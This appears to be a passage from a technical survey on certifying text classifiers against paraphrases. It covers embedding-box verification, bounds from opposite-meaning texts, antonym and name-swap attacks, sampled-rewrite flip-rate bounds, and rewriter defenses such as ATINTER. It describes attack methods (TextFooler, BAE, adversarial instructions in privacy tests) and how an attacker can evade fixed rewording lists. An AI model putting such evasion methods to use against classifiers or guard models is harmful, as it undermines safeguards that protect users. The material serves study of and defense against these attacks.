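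The small drop from 433 to 418 probably reflects a new random selection of boxes. In both years, about 40% of the boxes were provably safe, and each of the rest contained at least one point that the network misclassifies. With most of the methods in earlier sections, a missing certificate could mean either a vulnerable model or a loose bound. For networks of this size, the best verifiers have removed that uncertainty, so a higher score now requires a better network or better boxes.

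However, a counterexample here is a vector of 30 numbers, and the encoder may not map any sentence to it. The 60% is therefore not a failure rate on text. Some of those boxes may contain no misclassified sentence, and because of the embedding gap the verifier cannot determine which ones.

The reliability of a certificate also depends on the program that issues it. The 2025 results list 795 proofs by a tool called SobolBox on the same 1,080 boxes. The organisers check each counterexample by running the network on it. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 647 boxes, so at most 433 can be safe. At least 362 of SobolBox's proofs must be wrong, although the scoring penalised it for only 21 errors. The exact agreement between two tools in 2026 is better evidence that their counts are right.

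### Sentences of the wrong class inside verified boxes

Embedding error is meant to show whether verified boxes contain sentences that do not belong there. Casadio and colleagues measured it with about 40,000 rewrites of negative robot sentences and 12,700 of negative medical ones. They found no errors on the medical data and, at worst, errors in 3 of 3,400 boxes (0.09%) on the robot data. They conclude that the problem is real but does not seem severe in practice, though other applications may differ. They also say that developers could in theory remove the few affected boxes.

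Some of these errors come from the data. The robot data set labels the scrambled sentence "are robot you you a" as negative because it is ungrammatical, but the word-order edits turn positive sentences into very similar strings. Others are plain mistakes. For example, one affected box contained "You a chump", a rewrite of "Are you a chump?", which does not ask about being a machine.

The 0.09% is too low because its denominator, 3,400, includes all the boxes. The error count must cover only verified boxes, since it changes with the network even when the boxes stay the same. Marabou had verified 21.9% of the boxes for that network, or about 744, and 3 out of 744 is 0.4%, which is still small.

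Verification also screens out many of the errors. If a box contains a negative sentence that the network labels correctly, no verifier can prove that the whole box is positive. Sentences in a verified box can therefore count as embedding errors only if the network mislabels them. A low figure partly reflects the network's accuracy, so it is weaker evidence that the encoder separates meanings well.

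A more serious problem is that the check gives every rewrite the class of its original. If Vicuna turns a question about the chatbot into small talk, the new sentence still helps to define a positive box and can't be counted as an error. In the human study described earlier, annotators judged the label wrong for 20% and 24% of Vicuna's rewrites of robot sentences. Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna for five rewrites per sentence. If each had an independent 20% chance of a wrong label, about 67% of the boxes (1 − 0.8⁵) would contain at least one mislabelled rewrite. Mistakes probably cluster in certain sentences, which would lower this figure, and the verified boxes may contain fewer of them than the rest. But 67% is so far above 0.09% that we can't tell from the published measure how many verified boxes contain sentences of the wrong class.

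A negated robot question often keeps its label, and when it does, including it in a box that certifies a label does no harm. But it also raises generalisability, even if negation has changed its literal meaning, so generalisability is not the share of paraphrases that the boxes contain.

The low error rate also depends on tasks in which negation rarely matters. Casadio and colleagues say they left negation out when altering medical queries because "no pain when straightening knee" might no longer count as a medical query, although they list negation among the edits for one of the medical tests. With film reviews, negation would put negative reviews inside positive boxes, and the check would still count them as positive.

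The choice of negative sentences makes the test easier too. Most non-medical questions are about unrelated topics, so their vectors should lie far from the medical boxes. All the errors occurred in the robot data set, where the negatives closely resemble the positives. Casadio and colleagues also used the negative rewrites as the programs produced them, without searching for ones that fall in a verified box. A search might find cases that a large unguided sample misses, as with paraphrases that fool a classifier. Their result supports only the claim that ordinary rewrites of known negative sentences seldom fall in the verified boxes.

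### The encoder stays outside the proof

The complete classifier is f(u) = N(E(u)), where u is a text, E the encoder and N the small network. The proof covers only N. In terms of texts, its perturbation set is

B(x) = { u : E(u) lies in S }

This set can contain paraphrases that differ from x in every word, which no practical synonym list or edit limit allows. But only the encoder defines the set, so checking whether a text belongs to it requires running E on that text.

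The proof therefore leaves out the encoder E, which contains nearly all of the system's parameters. N has 30 inputs, 128 hidden units and two outputs, or about 4,200 parameters, while the smallest encoder has 22 million. If an unusual spelling or unexpected phrase makes E map a robot question to a distant part of the space, the classifier can miss the question even though the certificate for N remains valid. The generalisability test measures how often program-generated rewrites fall inside the boxes, but it does not prove that any given paraphrase will.

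Casadio and colleagues doubt that verifiers will ever catch up with the growth of language models. They say α,β-CROWN can handle networks with at most tens of millions of parameters, while BERT has 110 million and larger models have billions. They instead propose using the small verified network as a filter in front of a chatbot. The filter would pass a message to a tightly controlled rule-based system if the message's embedding falls in a verified box or the network labels it positive.

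For any single message, the certificate adds little to such a filter, because once the filter has computed E(u), it can run N on the vector with almost no extra computation and get the label directly. The certificate would be more useful as a guarantee about messages that nobody has sent yet, such as "every rewording of this question will trigger the disclosure". For that, a developer would also have to prove that E maps every rewording into the box. This requires bounding a transformer's output over a stated set of texts, so the developer again faces the loose bounds of deep networks and the need to specify which rewordings count.

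## Texts of opposite meaning inside the certified set

A certificate guarantees that the classifier gives the same label to every text in a perturbation set. If the sets of two certified texts overlap, the classifier must therefore give both texts the same label. If their true labels differ, it is wrong about at least one of them. For sets defined by the number of changed words, this limits the certified radius of any accurate classifier, whichever method computes the certificate.

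Let x and y be texts of equal length with opposite true labels, and let d be the number of words in which they differ. Suppose a classifier labels both correctly and has certified radii r_x and r_y around them. Start from x and change the differing words to those of y, one at a time. After k changes, the text is k substitutions from x and d − k from y. If r_x + r_y were d or more, one of these texts would lie within both radii and need two labels at once. So

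r_x + r_y ≤ d − 1

"The film is good" and "The film is bad" are one substitution apart, so a classifier that labels both correctly has a certified radius of zero at each. The certificate for "The film is good" therefore cannot cover the paraphrase "I enjoyed this movie", which is four substitutions away.

"Turkey is put on track for EU membership" differs from "Turkey is put on sale for Christmas dinner" in three words, so a classifier that labels both correctly can be certified on the first against at most two word substitutions. The reordered version of the EU headline is four substitutions away, so the certificate can't cover it. Counting insertions and deletions as well doesn't help, because "The film is not good" is one insertion away from "The film is good", and a classifier that labels both correctly can't be certified on either against even one edit.

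People can easily write texts that differ by only a few words but have opposite meanings. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of 2,500 film reviews without unnecessary changes, and got an acceptable version for all but 60. In one passage, a worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and "3 stars" to "8 stars". If those were the only changes, d is 2 and the two radii add up to at most 1.

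Two workers edited each review, and of the positions that at least one of them changed, both changed only 25.5% on average. Most reviews therefore probably have several texts of opposite meaning nearby, and a defender couldn't exclude them all by protecting a few key words.

The certified radius can be larger when the evidence for a label is spread across the whole text. If a news article needs 11 changed words before its topic changes, the original and the changed version can both have a radius of 5, the median reported for the masking method on news.

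### When the measured distance misleads

Tramèr and colleagues published a general form of this argument. They call a distance aligned with the true labels if every input is closer to all inputs with its own label than to any input with a different one. If the distance is misaligned, some input x is closer to an input y with a different label than to an input z with the same label. A radius around x that excludes y also leaves z unprotected, and a radius that includes y forces an error on y.

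They also prove that finding an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task. Given such a distance and one correctly labelled example of each class, a program could label any new text without error by copying the label of the nearest example. Replacing word counts with a cleverer distance therefore cannot fully solve the problem unless that distance already contains a perfect classifier. But a certificate needs only a set around each text that excludes texts of opposite meaning, and that set may also leave out most texts with the same label.

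*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that if inputs of different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is both accurate and robust at radius r. When distance is counted in whole-word substitutions, it has to be at least 2r + 1. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) describes measurements that found the classes in several image data sets far enough apart for the usual perturbation sizes.

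In *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, Chowdhury and Urner (2021) argue that robustness should not be required within the same radius for every input. They construct a case in which a radius only slightly too large makes the best robust classifier disagree with the most accurate one on half of all inputs. They instead give each training example its own ball, with a radius of at most half the distance to the nearest example with another label, so that balls with different labels do not overlap.

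A text data set contains few of the opposites that people could write. A collection of film reviews may include "The film is good" without including "The film is bad", and the nearest negative review in it may differ in dozens of words. Chowdhury and Urner's rule would then allow a radius that is far too large. The image measurements have the same weakness, because they compare only the images in each data set. Tramèr and colleagues explain that a classifier can be too robust and still fit its training data if the data lack close opposites.

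Certified accuracy on an ordinary test set can therefore be higher for a classifier that misses changes in meaning. Suppose that in eight of ten test reviews, changing one word reverses the meaning, and that the test set contains none of the reversed reviews. A classifier that labels every text correctly, including the reversed reviews, has a certified accuracy of at most 20% at radius 1. A classifier that ignores that word could score up to 100%.

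### Small changes that add up

Take the sentence "I give this film 9 out of 10" and lower the score one point at a time. Each version says nearly the same as the one before it, but after eight steps the film gets 1 out of 10. Call the versions x₀ to x₈. If no one-point step changes a classifier's answer, then

f(x₀) = f(x₁) = … = f(x₈)

and the classifier is wrong at one end. A classifier that is right at both ends must switch somewhere along the chain. The versions on either side of the switch cannot have certificates that cover a one-point step.

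*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes the extreme case of stability, a classifier that gives every input the same label. No change to the input can alter its output, so it misses every change in the true label.

The chain argument applies however we describe the perturbation set. It applies even to M(x), the set of all texts that readers take to mean the same as x, if readers accept each step as keeping the meaning but reject the combined change. In that case, no accurate classifier could have a certificate over M(x) for every text x, even if someone managed to write M(x) down. Texts near the boundary, such as reviews that give 5 or 6 out of 10, would lack certificates. Readers would disagree about many of these texts too, so their missing certificates are not a defect.

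A certificate for one text avoids this problem if its set covers only a single step. The problem arises when a method lets steps accumulate. Jia and colleagues prevented accumulation by judging each substitute against the original text. SAFER follows chains of synonyms and relies instead on its limit on set size.

### What it costs to keep opposites out

The radius argument does not apply to synonym lists, because their sets need not overlap. However, the lists for "good" and "bad" must have no words in common, in addition to excluding each other's headword. If both include "passable", then "The film is passable" belongs to the sets of both "The film is good" and "The film is bad", and a classifier that labels those two sentences correctly can certify at most one of them. In general, two sets overlap when the lists share a word at every position, so if two texts differ in only one word, a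 single badly chosen synonym can make their sets overlap.

The other types of perturbation set have their own ways of excluding opposites, and each one gives up some coverage:

| Perturbation set | How to keep opposites out | Rewrites that this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym lists | List no opposites, and no word that suits two opposite words | Unlisted synonyms, added or removed words, most changes of word order |
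| Radius in substitutions or edits | Stay below the distance to the nearest opposite | Any rewrite that changes as many words as the opposite does, or more |
| Ball around word embeddings | Shrink the ball, or move opposites apart in training | Synonyms outside the ball, texts of a different length |
| Box around sentence embeddings | Discard boxes that contain known opposites | Rewrites that only those boxes contained |

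Synonym lists can exclude texts of opposite meaning most easily, since removing "bad" from the list for "good" loses no real synonym. But the lists covered few whole-sentence paraphrases to begin with. Shrinking a radius to exclude opposites loses much more. If the nearest opposite is one word away, the radius has to be zero and the certificate covers only the original text. Embedding regions could in principle do better than both, but only if the network that produces the vectors separates opposite meanings.

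A developer can also choose to accept the errors, as Casadio and colleagues did for the chatbot that must disclose it is a machine.

### Digits that changed while the classifier's answer did not

As shown above, some errors are unavoidable inside a certified set that is too large. Experiments can show whether robust models make these errors in practice, and the clearest experiments use images.

Jacobsen and colleagues call an altered input an invariance-based adversarial example if the alteration changes its true label but not the model's label. This is the obstinate error from the first section, produced on purpose. Their attack takes an image of a handwritten digit, finds the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and copies some of the differences into the original. Changing about 26 of the 784 pixels made people see a different digit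 in 55 of 100 images.

Tramèr and colleagues compared several models on the altered images that people had read differently. All the models classified about 99% of unaltered digits correctly. On the altered ones, an undefended network matched people's labels 80% of the time, but five robust models did so only 27% to 58% of the time. With a second attack, which could change every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the undefended network matched people's labels on 33% of the images and the robust ones on 0% to 19%.

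Some of these changes were larger than the defences had been built to withstand, so those results show a side effect of robust training rather than a failure of the defences' guarantees. Models trained against larger pixel changes showed more of this side effect, agreeing with people less often. Even beyond the range used in training, the effect persisted, as a model trained against changes of 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on digits altered by 0.3 or more.

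The certified classifier described in the first section was proven to have 87% accuracy for pixel changes of up to 0.4. On 100 automatically altered images within that limit, it gave the original label to 96 but agreed with people on only 63. People saw a new digit in 37 of the 100, so a classifier that ignored every change would also score about 63%. On the images altered by hand, where people nearly always saw a new digit, it scored the 12% mentioned earlier. The proof correctly guaranteed that the classifier's output would stay the same, but the true label had changed in many of the images.

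One remedy is to train on both kinds of altered image. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) began with a digit classifier that correctly classified 80.0% of the hand-altered images and none of the ordinary adversarial examples. Adversarial training changed these figures to 57.9% and 88.9%. Training on both kinds at once gave a compromise of 71.0% and 79.0%. Training on one kind after the other worked less well, and people had to label the new images. When Rauter and colleagues used the attack program's labels instead, the undefended classifier's accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9%.

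### How often ordinary text models miss a change

Text models can ignore changes of meaning even when they haven't been trained to be robust. *CLINE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "creepy but ultimately unsatisfying thriller", which BERT correctly marked as negative. When "unsatisfying" was changed to "satisfying", BERT still marked the phrase as negative, although it was now positive. BERT also wrongly switched its answer to positive when "ultimately" was changed to "lastly".

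*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, by Gardner, Artzi and colleagues, proposed a systematic test for such failures. Experts make small changes to the examples in a test set, usually so that the correct label changes, and the model has to label both versions. Wang and colleagues ran this test on film reviews. BERT classified 92.2% of the originals and 89.8% of the reversed reviews correctly, but it classified both versions correctly in only 82.4% of pairs.

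These three figures also reveal how often BERT failed to react. If a is the accuracy on originals, b the accuracy on reversed reviews, and c the share of pairs with both versions right, then

share of pairs with exactly one version right = a + b − 2c

This gives 17.2% for BERT and 12.4% for RoBERTa. With two possible labels, a model that is right about exactly one version of a reversed pair has given both versions the same label. So BERT's label did not change for about one reversal in six.

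An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, lost much more accuracy than BERT on the reversed reviews that Kaushik and colleagues collected. Trained on the original reviews, it scored 79.3% on originals and 55.7% on reversed reviews. An LSTM trained on the reversed reviews scored 89.1% on reversed reviews and 62.5% on originals, so the reversed reviews were not simply harder. Each LSTM had apparently learned words, such as genre names, that went with a label in one collection but not in the other. Training on both collections gave 81.7% on originals and 92.0% on reversed reviews.

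*Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels* (2019) objects that edited reviews differ from the reviews people normally write, and that a test on real reviews from another domain would usually be more informative. This objection is fair when the goal is to predict a classifier's everyday accuracy, but it matters less for a certificate, which must hold for every text in the set, however unusual.

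In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) attacked a BERT model that answers questions about a passage, or replies that the passage contains no answer. They searched for changes to a question that raised the model's confidence without changing its answer. When asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after a Spanish attack, the model answered "San Mateo" with 98% confidence. When "Robert Oppenheimer" replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question, the model gave the same answer with 99% confidence.

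Attacks that swapped names succeeded on 54.7% of the questions the model had tried to answer, and attacks that swapped other words succeeded on up to 95%. Welbl and colleagues inspected 100 successful attacks of each kind and found that 84% of the name swaps, but only 51% of the other swaps, produced a well-formed question that needed a different answer. Multiplying these rates suggests that each kind of swap could produce a valid attack on nearly half of the questions.

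Training on randomly altered questions, with "no answer" as the correct response, lowered the success rate of name swaps from 54.7% to 18.9%. Most of the improvement carried over to names that had not appeared in training. The model's overall score did not fall, but the share of answerable questions it answered exactly right dropped from 70.1% to 66.1%.

### Whether robust training makes text models less sensitive

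Wang and colleagues compared ordinary training with FreeLB, which trains the model on worst-case changes to the word embeddings. They used a fixed collection of texts altered by TextFooler, whose labels should stay the same, and the reversed texts from the contrast sets:

| Model and task | TextFooler texts, ordinary | TextFooler texts, FreeLB | Reversed texts, ordinary | Reversed texts, FreeLB |
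|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 88.7% | 91.9% | 89.8% | 87.7% |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 93.9% | 95.2% | 93.0% | 92.6% |
| BERT, sentence pairs | 48.6% | 56.1% | 73.0% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa, sentence pairs | 55.1% | 58.1% | 75.2% | 74.6% |

FreeLB helped on the first kind of text and hurt on the second in all four comparisons. The losses are small, from 0.4 to 2.1 points, and Wang and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs, so the smallest losses could be chance. One of the new errors is on a review by someone who remembers the Muppets fondly from childhood but found the film dizzying. BERT correctly classified the review as negative after ordinary training, but as positive after training with FreeLB.

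Chen and colleagues found larger effects for SAFER's training method, which replaces words at random from synonym sets. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One attack replaced words with synonyms to change the model's answer. The other replaced a single word with an antonym from WordNet and succeeded if the answer stayed the same. The table gives the success rates, so lower is better:

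| Training | BERT, synonyms | BERT, antonyms | RoBERTa, synonyms | RoBERTa, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| Adversarial (A2T) | 21.7% | 56.5% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| Balanced | 25.7% | 34.3% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER training gave the best protection against synonyms and the worst against antonyms. The antonym attack's success rate also rose by 2 to 9 points on three other sentence-pair datasets. When Chen and colleagues used smaller training batches, protection against synonyms improved further, but antonym errors also increased. Larger budgets had a similar effect on digit classifiers, making them less sensitive.

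Chen and colleagues found that robust training with SAFER left models more vulnerable to antonyms. They say the same about A2T, an adversarial training method based on word substitutions, but their figures don't support this. With A2T, antonym errors hardly changed on the main task. On pairs of questions that might be duplicates, they fell from 44.9% to 36.3% for BERT and rose slightly for RoBERTa. SAFER training also made models miss more added or removed negations in the question pairs, but it had no significant effect on negation errors in the main task.

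The synonym sets may explain part of SAFER's result. Chen and colleagues took them from the nearest neighbours in GloVe, a standard set of word embeddings that has not been adjusted to keep antonyms apart. If some sets contained antonyms, the model was trained directly to ignore swaps between them. Sets without antonyms might give the same protection against synonym swaps with fewer antonym errors, so the experiment does not show that robustness requires the whole increase in those errors.

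The proposed remedy, balanced training, moves the model's internal vector for a text closer to the vectors of its synonym versions and further from those of its antonym versions. It lowered antonym errors by more than 20 points on the main task, but its gain against synonyms was less than half of SAFER's. The antonyms used in training came from the same source as those in the test, a problem similar to that of the synonym defences that shared a list with their attacker.

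These text experiments are weaker evidence than the digit experiments. In the digit experiments, Tramèr and colleagues searched inside a certified region and asked 40 people to label what they found. Chen and colleagues instead assumed that an antonym changes the correct label, although they give an example where it does not. Replacing "great" with "bad" in "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" leaves a sentence that still implies that there should be outdoor activities. This assumption inflates the success rates in every row of the table, but affects comparisons between the rows less. Chen and colleagues also did not report how many of the antonym texts lay inside a certified set, and FreeLB provides no certificate.

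The tasks are narrow too. Chen and colleagues chose sentence pairs because one antonym is likely to break the relation between two sentences. They also tried comments labelled as toxic or harmless, but adding toxic words fooled the models almost every time, so they could not measure an increase. Only Wang and colleagues tested sentiment in single texts, using film reviews, and the loss there was at most 2.1 points. All of these models are small by current standards. RoBERTa lost less than BERT under FreeLB but more under SAFER, so the results show no clear trend to extend to larger models.

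The missing experiments matter less for certificates that count substitutions or edits. If a short review has a correct label and a certified radius of 1, the certificate already guarantees that any one-word change that reverses its meaning will get the wrong label. Experiments are still needed to find out how many certified texts have such a reversal within their radius, and how far beyond the radius the classifier stays insensitive to reversals.

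## Guarantees over declared or sampled families of rewrites

Nobody can write down M(x), the set of all texts that mean the same as x, so a developer may prefer to offer a narrower guarantee. The developer can list some rewrites and check them all, or have a program generate rewrites at random and estimate how often they change the label. The developer can also convert every text to a standard form before classifying it, so that different wordings reach the classifier as the same text.

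### Checking every rewrite on a list

If the list is short, the developer can run the classifier on the original and every rewrite. If all the labels agree, this proves robustness for the whole list without bounds or votes. Forty rewrites take 41 runs, and the rewrites can differ from the original in every word. But the always-positive model from the first section would also pass, so the developer needs a second list of texts whose label has to change.

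In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, George Koomullil sets out a similar pair of requirements for an encoder E that turns texts into vectors of length 1. The developer declares two finite families of edits for each text x:

- G_inv(x), the meaning-invariant family, contains edits that keep the meaning, such as synonyms, a switch from active to passive, or harmless typos.
- G_sig(x), the meaning-changing family, contains edits such as negations, swapped names, changed quantities and reversed roles.

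Three numbers then describe how the encoder treats them:

R²_inv(x) = the largest squared distance between E(x) and E(x′), over all x′ in G_inv(x)
R²_sig(x) = the smallest squared distance between E(x) and E(x′), over all x′ in G_sig(x)
Δ²(x) = R²_sig(x) − R²_inv(x)

Δ² is the selective gap. It is positive when every listed change of meaning moves the vector further than every listed paraphrase does. Suppose an encoder gives these squared distances from "The film is good":

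| Listed text | Family | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| "The movie is good" | Meaning-invariant | 0.05 |
| "I enjoyed this movie" | Meaning-invariant | 0.30 |
| "The film is bad" | Meaning-changing | 0.12 |
| "The film is not good" | Meaning-changing | 0.20 |

The gap is 0.12 − 0.30 = −0.18, so the encoder fails. If the developer deletes "I enjoyed this movie" from the list, the gap becomes 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07 and the same encoder passes.

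Enlarging either family can shrink the gap but never widen it, because a new text in G_inv can only raise the largest distance and a new text in G_sig can only lower the smallest. The same holds for a direct check of labels, where each extra text is another chance for the classifier to fail. An auditor therefore can't make a weak model look robust by adding rewrites, but a developer can improve the result by leaving out difficult ones.

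Koomullil measured the gap on 209 short questions. GPT-5 wrote 25 paraphrases and 15 meaning-changing edits of each question, and three language models checked them. The gap was positive for only 30% of the questions with a commercial encoder and 20% with an open one. A paraphrase can restructure an entire short question, while a negation may change only one or two words.

The result also depended heavily on which edits were on the list. With the commercial encoder, the gap was positive for 97% of questions when the paraphrases changed only spacing, capitals or punctuation and the meaning-changing edits swapped names. It was positive for 45% when full paraphrases were compared with edits that changed a single detail, such as a date.

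The gap was positive for all 64 longer paragraphs with the commercial encoder and for 63 of them with the open one. The median gap with the commercial encoder was surprisingly large, at 0.39. In half the paragraphs, even the closest meaning-changing edit had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 or less to the original. That is a large drop for one changed detail in about 110 word pieces, so GPT-5 may have changed more of the text than it was supposed to.

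The output can change even when the gap is positive. In the test on paragraphs, 63% of the paraphrases changed which ten documents the commercial encoder ranked highest. The proof in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* guarantees only that a listed paraphrase changes the similarity to any document by at most R_inv, the square root of R²_inv. A retrieval decision is safe if its margin is larger than R_inv.

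For a text classifier, checking the labels directly is simpler. The second list should then contain only edits that change the true label. A pass supports the claim that this version of the classifier labels these particular texts correctly. If the list has 40 rewordings of "Are you a robot?" and a user types "is there a person on the other end", which isn't among them, the claim doesn't cover it. An attacker who knows the list can use a rewording that isn't on it, and a classifier trained on the list may have memorised the labels.

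### Sampling rewrites and bounding the flip rate

A program that writes rewrites can produce many more than anyone would list. Let p be the flip rate, the probability that a rewrite drawn from this generator changes the classifier's label for x. If the draws are independent, n of them all keep the label with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n draws without a flip, the 95% upper limit on p is the value that solves

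(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is close to 3/n. In medicine this is the rule of three, which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes as a way to limit the risk of a side effect that no trial participant had.

With 1,000 draws and no flips, the limit is about 0.3%. But if the flip rate really is 0.3%, an attacker who draws 1,000 rewrites from the same generator finds at least one flip with probability

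1 − (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Both 95% figures come from the same equation. If the true rate were at the 0.3% limit, a tester would see no flips only 5% of the time, so an attacker with as many draws would succeed the other 95% of the time. With 100 draws, the attacker would still succeed about 26% of the time. The true rate may be far below 0.3%, or even zero, but the test cannot show that.

To keep an attacker with 1,000 draws below a 5% chance of success, the developer would need about 58,400 draws without a flip. Even that number assumes the attacker samples blindly, and an attacker who learns from each attempt can do much better, as the experiments with invented stories showed.

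If a claim is about one text, all the sampled rewrites have to be of that text. Sampling one rewrite of each of 1,000 reviews bounds only the average flip rate across reviews, and an average of 0.3% could mean that three reviews in 1,000 flip on every rewrite.

### Certificates over distributions of prompts

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of bound to large language models and introduces a programming language for describing a distribution of prompts. A program draws independent prompts from that distribution, counts how often the model behaves as required, and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval, which extends the calculation above to any number of failures. One flip in 1,000 draws, for example, would raise the upper limit from 0.3% to about 0.47%. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that isolated failures are inevitable in such a large space of inputs, so a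 practical guarantee has to be statistical.

For each prompt, *BEAVER* (2025) proves bounds on the probability that a model's response breaks a rule, for example by revealing a private email address. It samples 300 prompts, each pairing a request with an adversarial instruction from a fixed collection. The results show with 95% confidence that each of five open models reveals an address more than 10% of the time on at least 42% of the prompts in the privacy test.

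That is a lower limit on failure, and a declared distribution is enough to support it. A model that fails on 42% of one plausible set of prompts has a problem, whatever other prompts exist. A declared distribution can't support an upper limit on failure for other prompts, because a low rate on one set doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

Proving a very low failure rate by counting also takes many draws. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a public authority set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to, as in aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁹ per input by counting would take about three billion draws without a failure.

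Their method, RoMA, needs fewer draws because it measures how close the classifier came to a mistake. It fits a normal distribution to the classifier's confidence in its most likely wrong label and calculates how often that confidence would cross a threshold. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) applied RoMA to sentiment classifiers, with up to 1,000 versions of each sentence made by swapping in words with similar embeddings. The result depends on the normal distribution fitting well, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that it doesn't always. They also treat failures as random accidents and make no claim about coordinated attacks.

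Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability that each test query produces a harmful response, then use the ten highest values to predict the highest value in a much larger sample. From 900 queries, they forecast the risk at 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of their misuse tests. This may reveal a danger that simple counting would miss, but it is a forecast rather than a guarantee, and it assumes that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries.

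### When the generator makes mistakes or users write differently

When a generator mistakenly changes the meaning of a text, any resulting change in the classifier's answer still counts as a flip. In a test of a model that answers questions about medical images, *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reports 114 changed answers among 861 predictions. In ten of these cases, the rewrite had changed or reversed the question's meaning. Such errors matter for a strict test even when they are rare. If 1% of a generator's rewrites change the true label, a perfect classifier has a flip rate of 1%, and its chance of getting through 1,000 draws without a flip is about 1 in 23,000.

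Developers can filter out bad rewrites, but a guarantee then covers only rewrites that pass the filter. The guard-model study by Pinneri and Louizos generated its ordinary paraphrases with a single prompt, "Rephrase the following sentence while preserving its original meaning and tone", and used a language model to reject bad ones. A bound based on these paraphrases would apply only to rewrites produced with the same paraphrasing model, prompt and filter. The request to keep the tone also excluded the rewrites that caused the most trouble for the guard models, such as imitations of Shakespeare and pirate speech.

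Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation*, work out how such a change of generator affects the guarantee. They use paraphrases of a question to test whether fine-tuning has made a language model worse at answering it. After t paraphrases without a failure, they conclude with 95% confidence that at least a fraction 0.05^(1/t) of the generator's paraphrases cause no failure. For 1,000 paraphrases this is 0.997, the same bound as before. The bound remains valid even if the auditor uses the results so far to decide when to stop. Their experiments used up to 100 paraphrases from each of two generators, which gives a bound of at most 0.970.

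Now suppose that users write differently from the generator. Let r be the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of texts. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no texts in common. The guarantee then becomes

share of users' paraphrases without a failure ≥ 0.997 − r

If r is 0.1, the guaranteed share is 89.7%. If the generator never writes the sentences users write, r is 1 and the guaranteed share is zero. For long texts, r may often be close to 1, because two writers with different habits rarely produce the same wording. Wang and colleagues do not estimate r, and they warn that their bound may be too optimistic for other distributions of paraphrases.

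The same difficulty affects conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) scores answers using m paraphrases of the input. If the user's text is itself a paraphrase, the guarantee can fall by up to m · ε, where ε measures how much the paraphrase generator's output changes when it is given a paraphrase instead of the original. With ten paraphrases and an ε of 0.02, a 90% guarantee could fall to 70%.

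A developer who has examples from the new distribution can repeat the test. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) requires this for its certificates whenever the generator, its settings or the mix of prompts changes. Each repeat takes one pass over a new labelled sample. This is practical when the wording of customers' questions shifts over time, but it does not help against a future attacker, because nobody has a sample of what that attacker will write.

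### Rewriting the text before classifying it

Instead of measuring how a classifier handles different wordings, a developer can try to remove the differences first. Let T be a program that rewrites each text into a standard form. The complete classifier is then f(T(x)), and it has a simple guarantee:

if T(x′) = T(x), then f(T(x′)) = f(T(x))

This holds for any classifier f, however large, because f receives the same text both times. If T turned "I enjoyed this movie" and "The film is good" into the same sentence, f would always give them the same label.

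Gupta, Blum and colleagues trained such a rewriter, called ATINTER, from the language model T5 in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023). They attacked a BERT classifier with TextFooler and saved each text after every substitution. ATINTER learned to turn each saved version back into the original and to leave unaltered texts unchanged. The intermediate versions matter because each substitution already makes the classifier less confident in the right label.

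They then placed the rewriter in front of three other classifiers of short film reviews without retraining it. The columns for TextFooler give the percentage of attacks that failed:

| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered reviews, alone | With ATINTER | TextFooler attacks that failed, alone | With ATINTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.4% | 92.0% | 4.8% | 24.0% |
| RoBERTa | 94.1% | 93.7% | 5.0% | 25.1% |
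| DistilBERT | 90.0% | 89.5% | 2.9% | 17.8% |
| ALBERT | 91.1% | 90.4% | 4.2% | 19.0% |

Across the three other models, the average gain was 16.6 percentage points, with a loss of less than one point on unaltered reviews. But TextFooler still succeeded against these models 75% to 82% of the time. Protection was much better on news, where a version of ATINTER trained on news articles raised the share of failed attacks from 18.2% to 73.0%.

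The benefit depended on the attack resembling the one used in training. Against BAE, which uses BERT to suggest replacements, the share of failed attacks on film reviews rose only from 33.9% to 34.2%. A larger rewriter helped more. Averaged over five attacks, BERT withstood 20.4% of attempts undefended, 21.9% with a rewriter of 60 million parameters, and 45.9% with one of three billion.

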